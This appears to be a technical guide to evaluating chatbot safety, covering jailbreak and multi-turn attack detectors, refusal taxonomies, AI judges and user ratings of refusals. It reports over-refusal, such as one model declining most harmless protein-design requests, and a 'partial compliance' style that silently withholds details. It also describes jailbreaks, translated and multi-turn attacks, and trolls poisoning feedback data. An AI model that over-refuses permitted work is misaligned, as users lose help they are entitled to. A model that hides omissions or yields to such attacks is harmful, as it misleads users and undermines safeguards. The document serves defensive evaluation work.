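Retraining the classifier only works if attacks change gradually, so the researchers built a second detector for new ones. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to other known harmful questions, and checks whether a language model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which was worse than the retrained classifier, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the classifier had missed. Detection was fairly easy for both because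 the dataset contains only reusable, single-message jailbreaks.

The share of attacks that Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, misses varies widely between tests. On Piet and colleagues' data, it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Jiang and colleagues translated 30 English jailbreaks from the same dataset into ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili. Across all 11 languages, the newer Prompt Guard 2 missed 47.3%. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on attacks that people had spread over several turns of conversation. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it missed 98.8%.

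Translated training data can fix much of the language problem. Jiang and colleagues trained one classifier only in English, and it caught 47.3% of the jailbreaks in their test. After they added translated examples to its training data, it caught 97.0%, with almost the same precision. The 330 attacks in their test are all versions of the same 30 prompts, so they vary less than 330 separate prompts would. People who attack a chatbot in Swahili may also word their prompts quite differently from a translated English template.

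Attacks over several turns are harder to detect, especially when people write them. WildGuard, another classifier, missed 2.4% of one set of attacks written by a language model, but 69.8% of the human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, which combines a classifier with a measure of how much a message differs from innocent ones, missed 61.6% of the human-written attacks. The last two percentages are consistent with a test set of 86 attacks, so a difference of a few points means little.

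Their scoring is also stricter than an evaluator needs. It counts an attack as missed unless the detector flags the conversation by the first malicious message, which suits a live system meant to stop the attack. An evaluator with finished conversations can read to the end, so recall should be higher.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to choose the threshold. The evaluator collects *n* attack conversations, chooses a target recall *γ*, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of them in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, it must flag at least 55. A new attack from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, averaged over the random choice of conversations. The guarantee doesn't extend to the new methods that attackers invent. When the researchers set the threshold on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the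 detector met the target in most cases but not all. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, since a detector that flags everything meets any target.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, had better results with a classifier that summarises each turn and then compares the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of attacks with 2.8% false alarms. When they replaced the comparison with a plain average of the turns, it caught 75.6% of attacks and false alarms rose to 4.6%, so the order and relation of the turns matter.

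This detector keeps only the last 24 turns of a conversation, so it could miss an early attack in a very long one. More seriously, conversations in its training data are labeled as attacks only if the chatbot produced harmful content. Failed attacks are labeled safe, so the classifier may learn to ignore inputs that an evaluator needs to find. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, which is another reason to test the detector on one's own data.

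The 2026 student attacks raise the same problem of distinguishing an attack's success from its aim. Sorokoletova and colleagues removed near-duplicate attacks and tasks outside their hazard categories, leaving 597 of the 1,364 conversations. They then compared their manual labels with Llama Guard's. The smaller version's labels matched theirs on 77.08% of conversations, and the larger version's on 69.54%.

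These labels recorded whether an attack had succeeded, and the comparison counted a conversation as unsafe if Llama Guard flagged any reply. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well Llama Guard detects attack inputs. An evaluator could still use the dataset to measure recall on Italian attacks, but not false alarms, because all the students were there to attack the model.

### Language models as labellers

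General-purpose language models can label inputs without training examples. The evaluator gives the model a message or conversation and asks whether it contains an attack. The model answers yes or no, so there is usually no threshold to adjust.

Jiang and colleagues asked several models whether each prompt in their test was safe or unsafe. GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them, far more than Prompt Guard 2 did, but both also flagged many more innocent prompts. Their precision was 91.6% and 85.5%, which implies that GPT-5 flagged about 30 of the 330 innocent prompts and Claude about 56. The question may have contributed to these false alarms, since a prompt can sound unsafe without being an attack. Asking about the user's apparent aim, with a four-point scale for uncertainty, would match the codebook better and might reduce them.

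The models had lower recall on whole conversations. In Hu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of attacks with 5.8% false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 66.1% with 4.3%. An older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 36.2% when it received only the last four turns. The researchers then gave it the full conversation, asked separate questions about the user's intent, the potential harm and known attack tactics, and flagged the conversation if any answer was yes. Recall rose to 47.1%, and false alarms rose from 3.4% to 5.8%. More recent models may do better, but a labeller should probably receive the entire conversation.

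Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 show how hard it can be to measure false alarms. GPT-4.1 flagged none of the innocent conversations that a language model had written for the test, but 14.0% of those from WildChat. Real conversations are probably messier and closer to looking like attacks. Some of the WildChat conversations may also contain attacks, in which case GPT-4.1 was right to flag them. A moderation filter that misses most jailbreaks would leave many of them in WildChat's public release, which Piet and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also used as a source of innocent examples. An evaluator should read some of these conversations before trusting a false-alarm rate based on them.

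### Human review of a sample

People have to check some of the labels, including those on inputs that no detector flagged. Reviewing only the flagged inputs measures the detector's precision but not how many attacks it missed.

A practical plan is to review every flagged input and a random 1 in 20 of the rest. Each attack found among the unflagged inputs counts as 20 when estimating the total. The evaluator can sample more heavily from long conversations or less common languages, where detectors are weakest, as long as attacks found there count for proportionally less. Reviewers should not know which inputs the detector flagged, because that could influence their labels.

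When attacks are rare, finding none in a sample is weak evidence that none were missed. If reviewers read 500 unflagged inputs and find no attacks, attacks could still make up about 0.6% of all unflagged inputs, or 60 in 10,000.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In ToxicChat's trial, four researchers labelled 720 messages and agreed 96.11% of the time. If that is the average agreement between pairs, kappa is only about 0.71. For the full dataset, two people checked each message that needed a human label and discussed their disagreements. They then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that both had missed. An evaluator could do the same for attacks, as long as a person makes the final decision.

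### Hostile users

A detector can also use a person's other messages, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. In 2022, Ju and colleagues tested this as a way to protect chatbots that learn from user feedback. They distinguished "helpers", who give honest feedback, from "trolls", who try to corrupt it.

Their main experiment used simulated users with about ten messages each, all labeled safe or unsafe by the user. Half the users were trolls, and in the standard version trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers compared two ways of finding the bad data. The message-level method removed any message whose label disagreed with a classifier's prediction. The combined method first removed users whose labels disagreed with the classifier too often, then removed any remaining suspicious messages individually.

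The message-level method caught 68% of the bad examples with 57% precision. The combined method caught 83% with 54% precision. The researchers then trained a new safety classifier on the data that remained. Its error rate was 31% with no filtering, 19% after message-level removal and 12% after combined removal, and would have been 8% with perfect removal.

They also tried a softer method that scores message *x* as

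score(*x*) = *α* *f*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) *g*(*U*).

Here *f*(*x*) is how trustworthy the message looks alone, *g*(*U*) is the average score of the user's other messages, and *α* sets how much weight each gets. Suppose someone asks "How long does that take?", which scores 0.9 alone. If their other messages average 0.2 and *α* is 0.5, the combined score is 0.55. If their other messages average 0.9, the score stays at 0.9.

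The methods worked poorly against what the researchers call "gaslight trolls", who send only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and label them all safe. The message-level method caught 12% of these examples and the soft method 7%. Removing whole users caught 63% without any mistakes, but the classifier trained on the remaining data had an error rate of 38%, compared with 21% without filtering, so deleting hostile users' data can make a classifier worse.

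The soft method also beat the message-level method on 527 messages that users sent to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. That test is closer to an evaluator's problem because the users were real and supplied no labels. However, the task was to find poor-quality messages in general, not only hostile ones.

User-level scores are better for choosing conversations to review than for labelling them. A troll may ask a sincere question, and marking every message from that person as an attack would inflate the measured share of attacks. The method also needs a way to link conversations by the same user. According to Kireyev, WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their internet address, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers. Even in WildChat, several people in one office may share an address.

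Repeated attempts are another useful clue to an attack. Kireyev attributes an odd result for one version of GPT-3.5 to users who kept retrying requests after a refusal. Retrying doesn't prove an attack, though, because a nurse who thinks the chatbot misunderstood her would also retry.

### From flagged inputs to the attack share

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 attacks and 490 of the other 9,800 inputs, so only about 27% of the 670 flagged inputs are attacks. An evaluator who counted every flagged input as an attack would report an attack share of 6.7%, more than three times the true share.

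This problem often doesn't show up in published precision figures because the tests contain so many attacks. Half of Jiang and colleagues' prompts were attacks, as were 41.7% of Hu and colleagues' conversations. The last column below shows what precision would be if only 2% of inputs were attacks, based on the published error rates. The multi-turn rows count conversations, and the others count single prompts.

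| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision at a 2% attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | English jailbreak templates | 86.9% | 1.0% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Jailbreaks in 11 languages | 52.7% | 2.7% | 28% |
| OpenAI moderation | Jailbreaks in 11 languages | 28.5% | 1.5% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | Jailbreaks in 11 languages | 99.7% | 9.1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jailbreaks in 11 languages | 100% | 17.0% | 11% |
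| Hu and colleagues' classifier | Multi-turn attacks, mixed sources | 92.1% | 2.8% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-turn attacks, mixed sources | 78.3% | 5.8% | 22% |
| WildGuard | Multi-turn attacks written by people | 30.2% | 5.0% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | Multi-turn attacks written by people | 73.3% | 14.0% | 10% |

At this share of attacks, only the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have more than half of its flags correct, and it had the easiest attacks to find. GPT-5 caught nearly every jailbreak, but more than four in five of its flags would be wrong.

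If the evaluator knows the error rates, a simple correction recovers the true share. Let *p* be the true attack share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of inputs that the detector flags is

*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the correct 2%.

The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5% but the evaluator assumes 4%, the estimate rises to 3.1%. Assuming 6% lowers it to 0.8%, and assuming 7% makes it negative. A mistake about recall matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 2.3%.

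A false-alarm rate of 5%, measured on 1,000 innocent inputs, has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. The true attack share could then be from about 0.4% to 3.5%. Using error rates from someone else's dataset is riskier still, because GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 14% within a single paper. Estimating the rates from a reviewed sample of the data in question is much safer.

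The correction estimates the number of attacks but doesn't show which inputs they are. To find the 180 real attacks among the 670 flagged inputs, someone has to read all 670, which would take about 11 hours at the pace of Ferrao and colleagues' labellers.

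## Labelling what the system did in reply

Labelling the inputs records which users attacked, but not what the system did next. A reply might score 2 out of 5 because the system declined a harmless question, because it gave the poison dose and the rater disapproved, or because it answered badly. A label on the reply shows which of these happened, provided someone assigns it before scoring starts. A rater who has already decided that a reply is bad may let that opinion affect the label, much as Miehling and colleagues' AI judge called an on-topic reply off-topic because the car request was dangerous.

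### Four outcomes

The simplest scheme combines two yes-or-no labels: whether the input was an attack and whether the system complied.

| | System complied | System declined |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Successful attack | Correct refusal |
| Innocent input | Ordinary answer | Over-refusal |

A plain refusal rate adds up the right-hand column, so it counts correct refusals together with mistaken ones. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models in May 2026. The requests came in sets of three that described similar tasks with different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a regulated toxin or similar high-risk protein. Kimi K2.6 looks safer than Grok 4.20 by overall refusal rate (94.6% against 46.3%), but it also refused 91.5% of the harmless requests, while Grok refused 3.0%.

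Youden's *J* measures how well a system separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer. It is the refusal rate on the first group minus the refusal rate on the second. A *J* of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. With the highest-risk requests in the first group, Grok's *J* was 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, while Kimi's was 0.038.

The result depends heavily on which requests go in the first group. The highest-risk requests still described legitimate research, so refusing them isn't clearly right. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that aimed at harm and had no research justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the high-risk research requests and 96.0% of the openly harmful ones, so its *J* is 0.13 if the first group contains the research requests and 0.92 if it contains the harmful ones. An evaluator who reports *J* should therefore say which inputs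 counted as attacks.

Some attacks don't fit the table. An insult contains no request, so "complied" has no clear meaning. The useful label is whether the system went off track, for example by returning the insult.

### Finer labels

The garden shop's assistant could respond to the question about poisoning the dog in at least nine ways.

| Label | What the reply does | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
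| Full answer | Does what the user asked | Gives the dose | Complied |
| Disclaimer | States a reservation but attempts the task | Warns that poisoning pets is a crime, then gives the dose | Complied |
| Partial compliance | Supplies a recognisable part of what the user wanted | Names the most toxic product but gives no dose | Depends on the part |
| Redirection | Does a different, safer task | Explains how to fence a vegetable bed | Declined |
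| Evasion | Neither does the task nor says that it won't | Chats about dogs and gardens | Declined |
| Ethical refusal | Declines and cites safety or rules | Says it won't help to hurt an animal | Declined |
| Technical refusal | Declines and cites lack of ability or information | Says it has no data on toxic doses | Declined |
| Bare refusal | Declines and gives no reason | Says only that it can't help | Declined |
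| No usable reply | Is empty, cut off or garbled | Stops after four words | Neither |

Disclaimers are easy to mislabel because they often begin like refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), which presents a taxonomy of refusals, has a good rule for this. The labeller judges what the reply does and ignores what it claims to do, so a reply that begins with a refusal but then gives the dose the user asked for counts as compliance.

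The taxonomy has three layers. The first records full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. For non-compliant replies, the second records the reason given, if any, which can be ethics, the provider's policy or a lack of ability. The third classifies the wording by whether the reply declines openly or by implication and by which of 11 features it contains, such as an apology, moral criticism or an offer of other help.

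Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, partly in 4% and not at all in 77%. A safety filter blocked the remaining 2% before any reply arrived. Among the non-compliant replies, 70% cited ethics, 6% cited policy and 1% cited a lack of ability, while 23% gave no reason.

Bare refusals are therefore too common to leave out, but some schemes have no class for them. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) is one. Among its examples of an ethical refusal is a reply that apologises and says it cannot help with a question about hacking. The reply never mentions ethics, so the label has to come from the question. This is a problem in attack data, where the evaluator wants the reply label to be independent of the input label. If the system tells a nurse only that it can't help, the evaluator can't be sure whether it treated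 her question as a poisoning attempt or had no information about the drug.

Redirection often overlaps with refusal, as in the careful reply with advice about fences. Under Pasch's rules, that reply is an ethical refusal, because the system still declined even though it offered an alternative. Weidener and colleagues group redirection with evasion in a class called "indirect refusal". Li and colleagues record the refusal and the alternative separately, and distinguish an alternative the system only offers from one it carries out. Separate records are better for quality scores, since advice about fences may be worth several points more than an empty offer to help with something else.

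A high share of technical refusals is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks than a high share of ethical ones. A system that says it has no data on toxic doses has declined, but it might have stated the dose if it had known it.

Partial compliance is the hardest of the four outcomes to label. On the highest-risk requests in RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview complied fully 16.2% of the time and partly 64.3%, so neither "complied" nor "declined" describes most of its replies. The partial replies could range from harmless background information to a full laboratory protocol with a warning attached, and Weidener and colleagues did not analyse which they were. For attacks, a workable rule is to count a partial reply as compliance if it contains any information the system should have withheld.

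A report should state which labels it counts as refusals. RefusalBench doesn't do this consistently. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies, its main results count direct and indirect refusals, and a supplement describes the main results as counting all three kinds of reply. For GPT-5.4 Mini on the highest-risk requests, these definitions give refusal rates of 31.0%, 42.1% and 45.9%. Studies also differ in how they count requests blocked by a filter. Li and colleagues left them out of their analysis of refusals, while Weidener and colleagues counted them as direct refusals. A separate label for blocked requests would let readers calculate the rate either way.

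### Pasch's refusal classifier

Pasch built a classifier that assigns five of these labels: normal answer, ethical refusal, ethical disclaimer, technical refusal and technical disclaimer. The replies came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put one prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Most replies there are ordinary answers, so Pasch searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and found about 6,700 pairs of replies. One annotator then labelled the 3,500 replies in 1,750 of these pairs.

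| Label | Share of the 3,500 replies |
|---|---|
| Normal | 40.6% |
| Ethical refusal | 17.0% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 2.9% |
| Technical refusal | 17.8% |
| Technical disclaimer | 21.7% |

Two rules settled most of the difficult cases. If a reply cited both ethics and a lack of ability, the annotator labelled it ethical. If a reply did not attempt the task, the annotator labelled it a refusal, however much it explained or offered instead.

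To check the labels, Pasch had GPT-4-turbo sort the same 3,500 replies without giving it any examples. Cohen's kappa was 0.67, which implies that the model and the annotator agreed on roughly three replies in four. Pasch then reviewed 50 of the disagreements and upheld the human label in 49. This result probably overstates the labels' accuracy, because the review came from the same project that produced them.

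GPT-4-turbo's typical errors would be easy for other judges to repeat:

- It read a closing question, such as an offer of further help, as an attempt at the task, and so labelled a refusal as a disclaimer.
- It labelled short, playful answers as refusals, including one in which the system claimed that it could bench-press 100 pounds.
- It labelled some plain answers as refusals or disclaimers although they contained no reservation at all.

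The one human error was a missed disclaimer in the middle of a long reply.

Pasch trained RoBERTa-Large, a fairly small language model, on 70% of the labelled data and tested it on 20%. It labelled 88% of the test replies correctly. Random guessing among the five classes would get 20%, and always answering "normal" would get about 41%. A random forest, an older method that here used only word frequencies, reached 80%. RoBERTa-Large also matched the annotator more often than GPT-4-turbo did, as expected of a model trained on that annotator's labels.

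Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the classifier labels the rarest class, ethical disclaimers. The test set had about 700 replies, of which only about 20 would have been ethical disclaimers. If the classifier had mislabelled all of them, its accuracy would have fallen by no more than 3 percentage points. In attack data, an ethical disclaimer often means that the system gave a warning and then complied, so evaluators need to identify these replies reliably.

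Other features of the training data make the classifier less reliable on attacks. The phrase search was more likely to find refusals with stock wording, so evasions and unusual refusals are probably scarce in the data. The classifier sees only the first 200 characters of the prompt, but many attacks are long and put the real request at the end. Pasch also excluded conversations with more than one user message. The classifier labelled 87% of replies in the whole Chatbot Arena dataset as normal. Refusals are much rarer there than in the test set, so a larger share of the replies it labels as refusals will be false alarms. Before using the classifier on attack data, an evaluator should check it against a few hundred hand-labelled replies from that data.

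### Keyword rules, AI judges and panels

A keyword rule labels a reply as a refusal if the reply contains a phrase from a list. It can work very well on plain refusals. Weidener and colleagues searched the first 600 characters of each of 150 replies and compared the results with the labels from three AI judges. The two methods agreed on 146 replies, and the other four were hedged refusals that the keyword rule missed.

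Matching known phrases works less well when the wording of refusals varies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the opening of each reply with a list of known refusal openings. This missed 2.5% of one model's refusals and 20.3% of another's. Most of the missed replies opened with deflection, pushback or unlisted refusal wording, and only 4.3% started as if complying and declined later. The method had to classify each reply before the system finished writing it, so a rule applied to the whole reply could do better.

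Keyword lists also go out of date. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0–4%. A list that relies on "I'm sorry" would now miss most refusals from those companies' models.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, used keywords to label the easy replies and an AI judge for the rest. The method first checks each reply for 48 refusal phrases. If a reply contains one of them along with more than 200 characters of text, the judge labels it as refusal, compliance or partial compliance. The judge therefore reads most disclaimers, as it should. But the method counts a substantial reply with no refusal phrase as compliance without further checks, so it mislabels evasions. It also counts any reply under 30 characters as a refusal, even "Yes, it's safe for carrots." The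 judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also one of the four models that Mittal tested. Weidener and colleagues sensibly excluded judges from any company whose models they were evaluating.

AI judges can be accurate if they have a good codebook. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 their definitions and 25 worked examples. It matched the human label for compliance on 95 of 100 replies, and for the reason on 72 of 77. It was less reliable at spotting alternatives that the system had carried out, with 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.61. The two people who labelled these replies agreed perfectly on compliance and reasons, but they had refined the codebook together over three rounds, so new labellers would probably agree less. A judge may also refuse to classify attack data because of its content, as GPT-5.5 did for about 0.5% of the replies.

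A panel takes a majority vote among several judges. Howard and colleagues used three safety models and checked them against three people on 50 replies. The panel matched the human majority on 45 replies, while one of its members, WildGuard, matched it on 48 alone. A difference of three replies is too small to show that WildGuard is better, but it does show that two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. In all five of its errors, the panel called a reply a refusal and most people did not, though the people split two to one each time. In two of these cases, the system had declined a request about something fictional, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records. The team's guidelines don't count a reply as a refusal if it says the request is impossible, and a codebook should settle this in advance.

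| Method | Labels | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search (Weidener and colleagues) | Refused or not | Three AI judges, 150 replies | 97.3%, kappa 0.94 |
| GPT-4-turbo without examples (Pasch) | Five classes | One person, 3,500 replies | Kappa 0.67 |
| Trained classifier (Pasch) | Five classes | One person, about 700 replies | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 with a codebook (Li and colleagues) | Full, partial or no compliance | Two people, 100 replies | 95%, kappa 0.86 |
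| WildGuard alone (Howard and colleagues) | Refused or not | Three people, 50 replies | 96%, kappa 0.92 |
| Panel of three (Howard and colleagues) | Refused or not | Three people, 50 replies | 90%, kappa 0.80 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since sorting replies into two classes is much easier than sorting them into five. Still, the results suggest that current methods can tell refusals from other replies about as consistently as people can. In Howard and colleagues' test, pairs of people agreed on only 82–90% of replies.

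### A faulty judge on the panel

The three judges on Weidener and colleagues' main panel were fairly consistent. They gave three different labels to only 2.0% of replies, and almost all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal.

The researchers then ran a smaller test of how different system instructions affected five of the models. Two of the usual judges were unavailable, so the researchers used replacements. One of these, Writer Palmyra X5, marked 58.1% of the replies it judged (1,335 of 2,298) as "non-responsive", a label meant for replies that are off-topic, cut off or empty. The other two judges used it for 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies. When the researchers inspected the affected replies, they found long technical answers, which the judge had mislabelled.

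The panel's tie-break rule probably worsened the damage from the faulty judge, which a majority vote should have limited. When all three judges gave different labels, the panel used the most restrictive one, and it ranked "non-responsive" as the most restrictive. The panel therefore adopted the faulty judge's label in every three-way tie where that judge chose "non-responsive".

Counting non-responsive replies as refusals reversed one of the findings. With those replies counted, DeepSeek R1 refused 93.3% of requests with no system instruction and 77.2% with an instruction to refuse when in doubt, so the instruction seemed to make the model less cautious. Without them, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the instruction increased refusals, as expected.

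Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because they count every reply labelled non-responsive as a non-refusal. With no system instruction, 78% of DeepSeek R1's replies had that label. The inspection makes this choice plausible, but a long reply can still be a refusal, and relabelling the replies with a working judge would have been safer. An evaluator can catch this kind of fault early by counting how often each judge uses each label before combining the votes, and by checking "no usable reply" labels against the length of the text.

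### Whether the reply is safe

Compliance and safety are different properties. If a user demands that the system repeat a word forty times and it does, the attack has succeeded but the reply is harmless. A system may also give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question about weedkiller. Evaluators who need a safety label often get it from a classifier that gives each reply a risk score.

Mendonça and colleagues tested such classifiers in DSTC12, the 2025 competition. Two teams took part, and the baseline was the small safety model Llama-Guard-3-1B. The organisers measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

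Suppose that two unsafe replies get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe replies get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an unsafe reply with a safe one. The unsafe reply has the higher score in five of them, so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It can be used to compare classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce.

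| System | Multilingual set | Cultural set |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.9648 | 0.4831 |
| Team 2 | 0.8517 | 0.4830 |
| Llama Guard baseline | 0.8097 | 0.5126 |

The multilingual set contained translated replies, some of them to attacks spread over several turns, and Team 3 did very well on it. The cultural set tested whether systems could tell when a reply broke the customs or laws of a particular place. The best score there was the baseline's 0.5126, close to chance. With 437 replies, the margin of error is at least 0.05 either way, so none of the three scores is distinguishable from guessing and the baseline's lead means little. The organisers suggest that the teams' training may have made their models lose cultural knowledge. Another explanation is that no system had learned the task, since the competition defined unsafe replies by hazards such as violence and hate, which have little to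 do with local customs. The labels may also have contributed to the low scores, since GPT-4o decided which replies broke a custom or law and only one person checked its decisions.

Team 3 still had an overall average of 0.9046, because the cultural set counted for only a small part of it. An evaluator with users in several countries should therefore look at each group separately. Translation can also cause errors. The organisers found that a cheaper translation model had made mistakes that affected the safety of some replies, and had to retranslate those test replies with a larger one.

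### Compliance and answer quality

SORRY-Bench, a widely used set of 450 harmful requests, tests whether a system refuses or complies. Labels of this kind count a poor answer as compliance, so they don't measure the quality of the answer. If the garden shop's assistant gives a dose that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the attack is still labelled a success. That is reasonable for a safety test, because the assistant should have declined and a wrong dose can still kill a dog.

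Measuring the quality of harmful answers directly takes experts, and few evaluators have a toxicologist on hand. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models treat these questions as forbidden, attacked the models, and checked whether the answers were right. The share of baseline accuracy lost is

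loss = (*B* − *A*) / *B*,

where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *A* is its accuracy after a successful attack, counting only the questions that it did not refuse.

In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. Its developers then train it to refuse arithmetic. An attack gets it to answer 60 of the 100 questions, and 36 of those answers are right. *B* is 80% and *A* is 36/60, or 60%, so the loss is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%. If the 40 refusals counted as wrong answers, *A* would be 36% and the loss would be 55%, but that figure would mix the quality of the answers with the strength of the refusals.

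The formula can still mislead if the attack works mainly on easy questions. Suppose the original model answered 54 of those 60 questions correctly, or 90%. Its accuracy on them then fell from 90% to 60%, a relative loss of 33%, not 25%. Comparing the same questions before and after the attack removes this bias.

Losses reached 92% in some of the 2025 tests, but a 2026 study found smaller losses in more capable models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a successful attack will produce a bad answer, and should record compliance and correctness in separate columns.

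Harmless users can lower answer quality too. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,638 tasks, such as booking a room, that required software tools. They wrote conversations with a cooperative user, then rewrote them to make the user vague, contradictory or otherwise unstable. The task stayed the same, so any drop in performance came from the user's behaviour. Nearly all the models did noticeably worse with the unstable users. Many of the failures had other causes, though, because no model completed more than 40% of the tasks overall, even with the cooperative users included.

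The models in this study had to make the right tool calls in the right order and leave the system in the right final state. A model that books the wrong room because the user changed the date twice has failed the task, but it hasn't refused or evaded the request. The labeller should mark that reply as complied and incorrect, and the user as unstable but not an attacker.

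## How people rate replies to attack inputs

People usually prefer an answer to a refusal, but much of the evidence comes from the people who made the requests. If the person rating a refusal is an attacker, a low rating may only mean that the refusal worked. An evaluator needs to know who gave each rating and what question the rater was asked.

### Votes for and against refusals

On Chatbot Arena, users vote for one of two replies to their prompt or declare a tie. Pasch analysed votes on 49,938 single-message conversations, using the refusal classifier's labels. The last column below counts each tie as half a win.

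| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Score with ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52.0% |
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

Normal answers win 36% of their comparisons and ethical refusals win 8%, a ratio of 4.5. If ties count as half a win, the ratio falls to 1.8. The second score is easier to interpret because it averages 50% across all replies, so a normal answer is about average and an ethical refusal is about 20 points below. Reporting only the win rates makes the penalty for ethical refusals look larger than it is.

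A tie between two refusals is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the user thought both models were right to refuse or that both were useless. Ethical refusals won 4% of votes against normal answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Ethical disclaimers won 27% against normal answers but 38% overall, partly because some of their other opponents refused outright.

Pasch then adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and the type of reply the opponent gave. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4. One explanation is that users hear an ethical refusal as a judgement of their motives, whereas a technical refusal only states a limitation. However, the two kinds of refusal answered different prompts, which could account for some of the gap.

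Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a 1.6-point higher one. For technical refusals, the similarity figure was 2.5 points, and length had no clear effect. Refusals probably vary much less in length than other replies, so adding a sentence to one is unlikely to raise its win rate by anything close to 9 points.

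Users were a little more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes, compared with 7% for the rest. If ties count as half a win, the scores are 33.5% and 26%. The tool misses most jailbreaks, so the unflagged group may contain many attacks, and the real difference could be larger. Pasch's breakdown by topic is unreliable because two pairs of topics have identical win, loss and tie rates despite very different numbers of refusals, which suggests a copying error.

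The voters chose to use a site for comparing chatbots, and nobody asked them why they voted as they did. Their preferences still affect which models look good. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled choices on the same site, by then called LMArena. They found that proprietary models gave better replies but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. A weaker model can therefore gain votes by answering prompts that a better model refuses.

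### A controlled study of refusal styles

Votes can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt, because different prompts draw different replies. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, avoided this problem by writing the replies in advance and assigning them to 480 participants in the United States.

Each participant sent eight neutrally worded requests and received a motive for each one. For example, a request about recovering deleted messages from a phone could come from someone helping a relative or from someone who wanted to expose another person's private conversations. Half the participants saw full answers to their four harmless requests and refusals of their four harmful ones. The other half saw the reverse. Every participant saw each of four refusal styles once:

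- a direct refusal, which declines and gives no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- "partial compliance", which gives general information, leaves out usable details and never mentions that anything is missing

The participants rated each reply immediately on several scales from 1 to 7, giving 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

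| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
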